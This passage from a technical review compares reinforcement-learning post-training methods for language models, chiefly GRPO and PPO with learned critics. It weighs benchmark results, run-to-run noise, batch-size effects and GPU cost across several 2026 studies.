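GRPO's own settings also mattered. Groups of four answers worked better than groups of two, while groups of eight added little. The best KL coefficients were 0.0075 and 0.01. Smaller ones did not help, and 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, was clearly worse. With a weak KL penalty, GRPO's answers became shorter and sometimes contained no reasoning at all, possibly because GRPO is biased toward short correct answers.

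Test settings can affect scores even more than training does. When Lian raised the token limit from 2,500 to 16,000 for another small model, its MATH-500 score rose from 52.2% to 73.4%, a much larger difference than that between any two algorithms in the table.

### Testing one technique at a time

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Tricks or Traps?*, tested the components of these algorithms separately. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 easy, medium or hard mathematics problems. Each batch had 1,024 rollouts, eight per question. Several techniques had opposite effects on the pretrained models and on the versions that Alibaba had already fine-tuned.

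Raising the upper clipping limit helped the fine-tuned models, but it had little effect on the pretrained ones and sometimes harmed them. At the usual limit of 1.2, clipping mostly affected words such as "therefore", "if" and "but", which often begin a new step in an argument. At 1.28, it mostly affected common words such as "is" and "the". The best limit for the larger fine-tuned model was 1.28, the usual DAPO value, but the smaller one did best at 1.32.

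Averaging the loss over tokens helped the pretrained models, while averaging over answers usually worked better for the fine-tuned ones. Leaving unfinished answers out of the training signal helped when the token limit was 8,000 but made little difference at 20,000. These results may explain why papers disagree about the same technique. But the fine-tuned models gained only about 2 points from training, so differences among their runs are hard to tell from noise.

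Liu and colleagues then combined two of the techniques that worked on pretrained models into a method called Lite PPO. It normalizes each reward by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the batch's standard deviation, and it averages the loss over tokens. Lite PPO beat both GRPO and DAPO on the pretrained models. With the 4-billion-parameter model, GRPO and DAPO collapsed soon after peaking, while Lite PPO kept improving.

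Despite its name, Lite PPO has no critic. It uses PPO's clipped loss, as GRPO does, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes it as GRPO with two changes. Its advantage estimates are almost the same as those of REINFORCE++ with baseline. The result is therefore evidence about which group-based method to use, not about whether to train a critic. The evidence is preliminary because the paper reporting the result presents the comparison as learning curves, and its published configuration lists a single seed.

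Liu and colleagues credit the batch's standard deviation with keeping updates small, but this can be only part of the explanation, because dividing by it sometimes gives larger advantages than GRPO does. If 95% of the answers in an easy batch are correct, the batch's standard deviation is 0.22. The only wrong answer in a group of eight then gets an advantage of −0.875/0.22, or about −4.0, while GRPO would divide by the group's own standard deviation of 0.33 and get −2.6. In another of Liu and colleagues' experiments, dividing by the batch's standard deviation made training on easy problems unstable, and removing the division fixed this. Removing it made little difference on hard problems, which fits Khatri and colleagues' finding that the choice of normalization hardly affects the performance ceiling.

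### Rankings that reverse with model size

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, built a framework that includes 51 algorithms and compared eight of them on GSM8K. Several of the eight are offline methods, which train on a fixed set of answers instead of new rollouts. Direct preference optimization (DPO), for example, makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference model.

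| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | Not run | Not run |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |

SimPO did worst of the methods in the table at the three smaller model sizes and best at 7 billion parameters. Li did not run online reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on its own new answers, at 3 or 7 billion parameters, so this reversal applies only to offline methods. The framework includes PPO, but the study reports no PPO results at any size.

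Answer format also explains much of the reversal. The scores in the table count only answers in the required form, which is why the untrained 3-billion-parameter model got 10.7%. It scored 62.9% under a more lenient check. At 7 billion parameters, the lenient check lowered SimPO's score by 4.9 points and raised that of supervised fine-tuning by 3.9, which shrank the gap between them from 9.4 points to 0.6.

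The gaps also shrank on harder problems. Li tested five of the 1.5-billion-parameter models on MATH after training them only on GSM8K. Their GSM8K scores spanned 19.3 points, from SimPO to GRPO. Their MATH scores spanned only 0.54 points, from 26.50% to 27.04%, and GRPO came fourth. With 5,000 test problems, each MATH score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the order is meaningless. An algorithm's lead on the training task, especially a lead that depends on format, is poor evidence that the algorithm produces models that are better at mathematics.

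Putting many algorithms in one codebase doesn't guarantee a fair test of each. CISPO scored 0.15% and 5.2% at the two smaller sizes, where most of its tokens were clipped and the KL calculation produced invalid numbers. Since CISPO did well in Khatri and colleagues' much longer runs, the problem is more likely a fault in this implementation or its settings than a flaw in the method.

Li also found a bug that hid the variation between training runs. The program that ordered the training data ignored the seed, so three DPO runs at 1.5 billion parameters were identical and all scored exactly 51.18%. After the fix, the scores of such runs had a standard deviation of 0.6 points. At 3 billion parameters, two DPO runs scored 16.5% and 12.4%.

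### Learned and shaped rewards

The comparisons so far mostly rewarded correct final answers. In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared PPO and GRPO using a process reward model they had trained on debates among several copies of a larger model. They trained with each method on four datasets and tested on GSM8K and medical exam questions. PPO averaged 53.1% on GSM8K and GRPO 52.6%, and on the medical questions PPO averaged 49.7% and GRPO 49.6%.

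This near-equality is weaker evidence than it seems because the paper describes PPO inconsistently. In one appendix, PPO uses a learned critic, but in another, it computes advantages by normalizing the rewards of several answers to the same question, as GRPO does. If the second description is right, the experiment compared two nearly identical methods. In a related experiment, the reward also raised an 8-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score only from 88.2% to 88.6%, which leaves little room for the algorithms to differ.

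Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, found a case where PPO failed and GRPO did not. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to call software tools in response to Spanish requests. Before this training, the model often chose the right tool but gave it English text, such as "gluten-free bread" when the user had asked for "pan sin gluten". The reward gave partial credit for choosing the tool and supplying all the required fields, and a language model judged whether the text was in the right language.

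In one experiment, Chauhan and colleagues tripled the reward on the tokens that filled in those fields:

| Method | Weight on those tokens | Right language | Whole call correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 71.1% | 45.4% |
| PPO | 3 | 50.8% | 25.9% |
| GRPO | 1 | 74.0% | 55.3% |
| GRPO | 3 | 77.7% | 55.9% |

The extra weight left PPO at roughly the level of the untrained model, while GRPO improved slightly. Chauhan and colleagues attribute PPO's result to normalizing advantages over the whole batch, which mixes questions with very different rewards. Another possible cause is that PPO adds up the rewards of later tokens, so a larger reward on certain tokens may favor calls that contain more of them. The researchers did not test either explanation separately.

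Without the extra weight, it is unclear which method was better. In a separate comparison with the same type of reward, PPO got 58.4% of whole calls right and GRPO got 66.9%. A third table lists PPO at 58.4% and GRPO at 55.3%. The paper does not explain why the scores differ for the same settings.

The choice of checkpoint also changed the ranking. After a fixed amount of training, supervised fine-tuning got 40.4% of whole calls right and GRPO got 51.5%. At the checkpoints that did best on validation data, supervised fine-tuning reached 67.4% and GRPO reached 55.3%.

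### Why PPO and GRPO score so similarly

On short tasks with a reward only at the end, PPO and GRPO can be almost the same method. At λ = 1, PPO's critic and GRPO's group average both estimate how likely the model is to succeed, so the choice between them mainly affects noise and compute. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, but this has had little effect on final scores.

The small single-turn studies fit this account. They make a large general advantage for either algorithm unlikely on such tasks, but they cannot rule out a difference of a point or two. With a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1 point between runs, reliably detecting a 1-point difference would take about 8 to 16 runs per method, and Zhou and Lian each report one. When the scores are equal, Zhou's timing results favor GRPO. The studies also don't test long tasks with many steps, where a critic that can tell good steps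 from bad ones can help more.

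## When a learned critic is worth its cost

On short tasks, PPO and GRPO score about the same, so a critic seems to add little. Wei and colleagues list memory, simpler code and unreliable value estimates as the reasons open projects gave for dropping critics. Unreliable estimates are the most serious problem because they can push the policy in the wrong direction. They do the most damage in long answers, where credit for individual steps would be most useful. Later work traced much of the unreliability to how developers trained their critics, and identified conditions in which a well-trained critic is worth using.

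### Repairs from 2025

*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) builds on two diagnoses from 2025. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues proposed two repairs for PPO on long chains of reasoning. The first is to train the critic before changing the policy, because a new critic's predictions are poor. The second is to separate two uses of λ, the parameter that controls how much advantages depend on the critic. Standard code uses the same λ to compute the critic's training target, so at any value below 1 the critic learns partly from its own earlier predictions. Setting λ to 1 for the target only makes the critic learn from the observed reward.

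VAPO, a method published a few weeks later, added a λ that depends on the length L of the answer:

λ = 1 − 1/(αL),

where α is a constant. At the first token of a long answer, the final reward then keeps a weight of about e^(−1/α), whatever the length. With α = 1.5 and 10,000 tokens, λ is 0.99993 and the weight is 51%, where a fixed λ of 0.95 would leave almost nothing.

Outside tests of VAPO have had unimpressive results. In *Privy to the Foil*, Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models on mathematics and averaged the scores across five benchmarks. With the 4-billion-parameter model, VAPO scored 45.3% and GRPO scored 45.2%. With the 8-billion-parameter model, VAPO scored 47.6% and GRPO scored 48.3%.

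Open-Reasoner-Zero used plain PPO with λ = 1, which removes bootstrapping, so the critic supplied only a baseline to subtract from the final reward. The model's gain on AIME 2025 held up in independent testing, so plain PPO can work on reasoning tasks. But those tests included no GRPO model trained from the same base model on the same data, so they can't show whether the critic helped.

### Value changes that critics miss

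A critic's main advantage over GRPO should be telling good steps from bad ones within an answer. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does this in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*. They stopped each of 64 answers at 19 points and had the policy continue from each point 128 to 256 times. The share of continuations that succeed estimates the true value at that point.

These values often changed sharply within an answer, while the critic's predictions stayed nearly flat and sometimes moved in the opposite direction. The critic could distinguish good answers from bad ones but could not identify the steps that made the difference. Li and colleagues call this value flattening.

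Part of the explanation is that every position in an answer has the same training target, the final reward R. If vₜ is the prediction at position t and v̄ is their average, the critic's loss on one answer is

average of (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + variance of the vₜ.

The last term penalizes any variation in the predictions. In the earlier counting example, the critic's predictions for the correct answer were 0.25, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.92. Their loss is 0.370, of which 0.073 is variance. A critic that predicted the average, 0.455, at every position would have a lower loss on this answer, 0.297, even though its predictions would not identify the decisive step.

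With unlimited data, this penalty would do no harm, because the true values still give the lowest average loss over all answers. In practice, the exact opening of a long answer almost never occurs twice, so the critic has to generalize from single outcomes. Because neighboring positions share nearly all their text, they produce nearly the same gradient, and training on thousands of them adds less information than thousands of independent examples would.

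Li and colleagues' repair, SP³O, computes the critic's loss at only three points, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through the answer, with a fourth near the end of long ones. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks and six general reasoning benchmarks:

| Starting model | Benchmarks | PPO | GRPO | PPO with SP³O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Mathematics | 37.6% | 39.3% | 45.6% |
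| Qwen3-4B-Base | General reasoning | 52.0% | 56.4% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Mathematics | 48.5% | 47.9% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | General reasoning | 64.4% | 64.9% | 66.4% |

The gains are large only for the smaller model, whose ordinary PPO run was weak. Using fewer positions cannot fully explain them, because three randomly chosen positions gave 36.6% on mathematics, slightly worse than ordinary PPO. Spacing the positions evenly and covering the end of the answer seem to matter. Adding the fourth position raised the score from 44.1% to 45.6% and almost eliminated repetitive text.

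### Testing critic repairs one at a time

Qi and colleagues looked for the causes of instability by changing one part of PPO at a time. They reused the 1,460 solvable mathematics problems from the FP16 experiments.

With λ = 1, ordinary PPO improved and then collapsed because of its clipping limit, not its critic. The limit is 20% of a token's probability, so a token at 80% can fall by 16 percentage points while one at 1% can rise by only 0.2. DPPO, which applies the same absolute limit to every token, made training stable. Lowering λ to 0.99 made training with DPPO unstable, so Qi and colleagues used that setting to test fixes for the critic.

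The first repair was to keep predictions within the possible range of rewards. A critic normally outputs any number, and theirs predicted values outside the range of 0 to 1 even though every reward was 0 or 1. They passed the raw output z through

V = 1/2 + arctan(z)/π,

which always lies between 0 and 1. Training then became stable.

Next they trained the critic on the observed reward, as Yuan, Yue and colleagues had proposed. This also revealed that explained variance had been misleading. Explained variance is 1 minus the variance of the critic's errors divided by the variance of its targets, so it equals 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a constant guess. Measured against the bootstrapped target, it quickly approached 1 because that target contained the critic's own predictions, even though training remained unstable.

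They also stopped rescaling advantages over the batch. As a policy approaches perfect accuracy, its advantages and updates should shrink toward zero. Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation enlarges what remains, including noise, and subtracting the batch mean can even turn a small positive advantage negative. Without the rescaling, the model fitted the training problems about as well and did better on AIME 2025. This supports Chauhan and colleagues' suspicion that rescaling caused PPO's failure on Spanish tool calls.

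The last step was a length-dependent λ with α = 0.4. A fixed λ of 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but accuracy on AIME 2025 fell after an early peak. Setting λ = 1 avoided that decline but slowed learning. The length-dependent λ fell between the two.

Qi and colleagues then compared their full recipe with Dr. GRPO on the same number of rollouts, sampling one answer per question for the critic and 16 for the group. On about 40,300 mathematics problems, the critic recipe did better with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With two 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts models, it did better on the fine-tuned one and about as well on the pretrained one. On open-ended tasks graded with a rubric, it learned faster, but the group method eventually caught up. These results suggest that a carefully trained critic can match a group while sampling only one answer per question. The comparison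 leaves out the compute used to train the critic, so it does not show that the critic recipe needs less compute overall.

### Giving the critic hidden information

Developers discard the critic after training, so they can give it information the policy will never have, such as the reference answer. A critic with this access is called privileged. The extra information doesn't bias the baseline because it doesn't depend on the token the policy samples next.

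It is less clear whether giving the critic the reference answer or a rubric helps. Qi and colleagues found that, on the 1,460 problems, giving it the reference answer sped up training, but accuracy on AIME 2025 peaked and declined earlier. On the larger set, the reference answer also improved accuracy on AIME 2025. On the open-ended tasks, giving the critic the rubric made its predictions more accurate but did not improve the policy.

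Wei and colleagues found almost no benefit in mathematics from giving the critic the reference answer. At the last token of an answer, this privileged critic had an explained variance of 0.97, compared with 0.53 for an ordinary critic. But the two were nearly identical near the start, and the trained policies' average test scores differed by at most 0.3 points. Access to the reference answer mostly helps a critic grade a complete solution, which is too late to identify which early step mattered.

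Liang and colleagues gave the critic other attempts at the same question, one correct and one wrong where possible, along with their grades. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the policy averaged 50.3%, compared with 43.5% for ordinary PPO and 46.2% for DAPO, the best of the other methods. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it averaged 51.6%, compared with 47.9% for PPO and 49.3% for DAPO. Perhaps seeing where other attempts went wrong is more useful partway through a solution than knowing the final answer. However, the method samples eight answers per question, so it loses the critic's advantage of needing only one.

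### Bias against noise

Most of these comparisons use a single batch size. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* varies batch size, how strongly PPO bootstraps, and how long the task is. Wei and colleagues did more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models.

Their analysis concerns the direction of an update, since common optimizers largely ignore the size of the gradient. Let c be the cosine of the angle between a method's average gradient and the true one, so that c = 1 means no bias in direction. Let v be the variance of the gradient from a single rollout, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. For a batch of B rollouts,

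expected cosine with the true gradient ≈ c / √(1 + v/B).

The formula comes from splitting the batch's gradient into its average and random noise. The noise doesn't change the average component along the true gradient, but it multiplies the gradient's typical length by √(1 + v/B), so the batch's gradient is less closely aligned with the true gradient. A larger batch shrinks v/B but cannot raise the cosine above c.

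A critic usually lowers v, while bootstrapping from its imperfect predictions lowers c. Suppose GRPO has c = 1 and v = 4,000, and PPO has c = 0.9 and v = 1,000. (The numbers are invented, though 4,000 is close to a value that Wei and colleagues measured for GRPO.)

| Rollouts per update | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 2,048 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| 65,536 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

The curves cross at

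B = (c_P² v_G − c_G² v_P) / (c_G² − c_P²),

where P stands for PPO and G for GRPO. This gives about 11,800 rollouts here. With lighter bootstrapping, say c = 0.99 and v = 3,000 for PPO, the crossing moves to about 46,000, and the two methods are nearly equal long before that.

Longer tasks make the gradient noisier because each action adds randomness, while the final reward stays between 0 and 1 however long the task is. Wei and colleagues prove an upper limit on v that grows in proportion to the number of actions, provided the true gradient does not shrink.

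They checked the formula on two simulated control tasks: Pendulum, in which a motor swings up a pole, and HalfCheetah, in which a robot runs. In each task, about two million rollouts gave a nearly exact gradient. The formula's median error was 0.015 in Pendulum and 0.003 in HalfCheetah. When episodes lengthened from 5 to 200 actions, GRPO's v rose from 13 to 533 in Pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah. The critic did not always reduce noise, however. In HalfCheetah, PPO had the lower v in 66 of 90 comparisons.

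Training results followed the same pattern. In Pendulum, GRPO outperformed heavily bootstrapped PPO starting at a batch size of 4 with 5 actions, 256 with 25 actions, and only at 65,536 with 200 actions. PPO without bootstrapping did almost exactly as well as lightly bootstrapped PPO, so in these tasks the critic could be useful as a baseline even when its later predictions never replaced an outcome.

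### Results by batch size

In Wei and colleagues' runs with language models, PPO sampled one answer per question and GRPO up to 16. For mathematics, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,000 problems with three seeds and tested it on five benchmarks. They also trained a terminal agent, based on Qwen3.5-4B, to solve tasks by running shell commands for up to 64 turns. Hidden tests determined its reward, and they evaluated it on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and TB-Lite.

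The PPO columns differ in α, and smaller values mean heavier bootstrapping. At the first token of a long answer, the final reward keeps under 0.01% of its weight when α = 0.1, 14% when α = 0.5, and 51% when α = 1.5.

| Task | Rollouts per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3% | 42.4% | 43.0% | 41.5% |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3% | 44.7% | 45.2% | 44.3% |
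| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9% | 45.9% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5% | 46.0% | 47.3% | 47.2% |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3% | 46.3% | 48.1% | 47.9% |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1% | 46.9% | 48.2% | 48.1% |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1% | Not run | 33.8% | 32.0% |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9% | Not run | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9% | Not run | 39.1% | 38.5% |

In mathematics, the best of three PPO versions beat GRPO by 2.7 points at a batch size of 4 and by 1.9 at 16. Picking the best version favors PPO a little, but all three beat GRPO at both sizes. At 1,024 rollouts and above, GRPO tied with the lightly bootstrapped versions and beat the heavily bootstrapped one. In terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at 512 rollouts, and all three methods tied at 2,048.

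The terminal results come from one training run per setting. The published error bars show variation across repeated tests of the same model, not across training runs. At 512 rollouts, for instance, PPO with α = 0.5 was 4.3 points ahead of α = 1.5 on validation tasks but 1.3 points behind on the benchmarks. PPO's lead over GRPO is more convincing because it appeared in both versions at both smaller batch sizes, and on validation tasks too.

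PPO also had help that GRPO lacked, because its critics started from a pretrained critic and received hidden information, which for terminal tasks meant the grading tests and the target state. Wei and colleagues found that this help made little difference in mathematics but did not check its effect for the agents. Mathematics and terminal tasks also differ in many ways besides length, and each was tested with only one starting model. Length may explain why GRPO needed larger batches to catch up in terminal tasks, but only the control experiments varied length separately.

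### The cost in GPU time

Training with a critic at a batch size of 128 can use less compute than training without one at 512. On terminal tasks, PPO with α = 0.5 reached 33.8% at the smaller batch size in an estimated 91 GPU-hours, while GRPO needed the larger batch size and 342 GPU-hours to reach 32.9%.

The 91 hours exclude about 50 hours that Wei and colleagues spent pretraining the critic. They pretrained it once for all the PPO runs, but a developer doing a single run would need about 141 hours in total, still well under half of what GRPO took.

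At 2,048 rollouts, the critic no longer improved accuracy, and GRPO matched both PPO versions with 18% to 29% less compute. In mathematics, GRPO at 1,024 rollouts had the highest average score and used less compute than any run with a larger batch. A critic therefore saves compute when it reduces the number of rollouts needed, but uses extra compute when the batch is already large enough.

### One rollout per question

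A critic also removes the need for groups, which helps in asynchronous training. GRPO cannot use an answer until every other answer in its group is finished. Agent episodes vary greatly in length, so by the time the longest one in a group finishes, the short ones are stale, meaning they came from an older version of the model.

Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, therefore sample one rollout per question and train on it as soon as it arrives. Their method, SAO, relies on a pretrained critic that they update twice for every policy update. They freeze the critic's attention layers, which combine information across tokens, because those layers had produced very large gradients. They skip tool output when computing advantages, since the policy did not write it.

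For stability, they also drop tokens, much as IcePop does. In mathematics, they drop a token whenever the ratio of its new to old probability falls outside the range from 0.7 to 6.

They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with 128 rollouts per update. The mathematics tests allowed the use of Python:

| Test | Starting model | Plain GRPO | GRPO with token dropping | SAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
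| AIME 2025 | 80.4% | 84.2% | 93.5% | 97.3% |
| BeyondAIME | 53.3% | 54.8% | 70.8% | 74.8% |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 75.2% | 76.0% | 84.0% | 88.3% |
| IMOAnswerBench | 53.3% | 55.8% | 70.0% | 74.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 23.0% | Not reported | 27.0% | 29.8% |

Plain GRPO collapsed near step 160, and its scores come from just before the collapse. Much of SAO's lead over plain GRPO is due to token dropping, which let GRPO keep training and added 8 to 16 points on the mathematics tests. SAO scored about 4 points higher than GRPO with token dropping, though the two had scored about the same for roughly the first 400 steps.

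The lead on SWE-bench Verified is less certain. The 2.8-point difference is 14 of 500 problems, and a single score near 30% has a standard error of about 2 points. Hou and colleagues report no repeated training runs.

Their ablations show that accuracy depends heavily on training the critic well. When they updated all of its layers, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell to 90.6%, below that of stable GRPO. Ordinary VAPO collapsed near step 90. Replacing the critic with the average of the last eight rewards for the same question gave 79.8%, slightly below the starting model.

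Zhipu used SAO to train the agents in GLM-5.2, a model with 750 billion parameters, so a critic can work at that scale.

### SAO without a pretrained critic

SAO's pretrained critic is not public. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Li²SAO*, reproduced the method without it. They initialized the critic from a copy of the policy and trained it for only ten steps before starting to train the policy. They trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models for 500 steps and averaged pass@1 over three years of AIME.

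When the model wrote a single answer without tools, GRPO led the critic version by 9.9 points at step 100 and 11.1 at step 200, but by only 1.7 at step 500. When the model could call Python over several turns, GRPO led by 6.0 points at step 100, but the critic version finished 1.4 points ahead. Both final differences are small enough to be variation between runs, so GRPO's early lead is the clearer finding.

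The critic's poor early predictions largely explain the slow start. At step 10, the policy was already training on them, although their explained variance was about −3 on single answers and −5 on tool use, far worse than a constant guess. Explained variance reached zero around step 30 on single answers and step 36 on tool use. On tool use, it then rose to about 0.4 by step 200, as the accuracy gap narrowed.

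Bai and colleagues avoid this slow start by beginning with groups of eight answers. The policy learns from GRPO's advantages while the critic learns to predict how each answer's reward differs from its group's average. Training switches to one answer per question once the critic ranks right answers above wrong ones reliably enough, which took about 140 steps. The method scored 67.0% on single answers and 64.6% on tool use, compared with GRPO's 63.6% and 61.8%.

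On SWE-bench Verified, the version without groups beat GRPO by only 0.8 points (four problems) with one 30-billion-parameter model and 0.4 points (two problems) with another. The hybrid beat GRPO by 2.6 and 1.4 points. These runs do not confirm a large advantage for critics in programming, but they are a weak test of SAO itself because they did not use a pretrained critic.

### Conditions that favor each method

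A critic is most useful when rollouts are scarce or take a lot of compute to generate. In Wei and colleagues' terminal tasks, generating rollouts took about 80% of GRPO's compute, not counting the machines that ran the shell commands. PPO's lead in that setting at 128 and 512 rollouts per update justified the extra training. SAO's gains also came on long tasks with batches of 128.

A critic can also save time in asynchronous training. Zhou found GRPO nearly 30% faster than PPO in ordinary single-turn training, but waiting for groups of answers to finish can reverse this. Bai and colleagues' GRPO runs on single answers took 51.5 hours on eight GPUs, or 36.4 hours with more of the GPUs assigned to generation. The critic version took 31.8 hours and the hybrid 28.9 hours, even though both also had to train a critic.

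Group-based methods can't be used in some settings, such as learning from live users who each give one reaction to one answer. Hou and colleagues simulated this with a writing task in which the preferred style changed during training. After each change, SAO recovered faster than a method that compared every reward with the average of the last 128 rewards, because that average still included rewards from the old style for a while.

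GRPO is the better choice for short, single-turn tasks with large batches. In mathematics, it matched or beat every version of PPO with 1,024 or more rollouts per update, without needing a critic. It is also safer for short runs when no pretrained critic is available, since Bai and colleagues' version with a critic was still far behind after 200 steps.

If a developer uses a critic on long answers, the evidence favors pretraining it, training it on observed rewards and bootstrapping only lightly. The batch size at which GRPO catches up is harder to predict. DeepSeek used 512 rollouts per update for R1-Zero, and the two methods would be close at that size in Wei and colleagues' mathematics runs. But Wei and colleagues limited answers to 4,096 tokens, while R1-Zero's could reach 65,536, and longer answers may give the critic an advantage even at much larger batch sizes.
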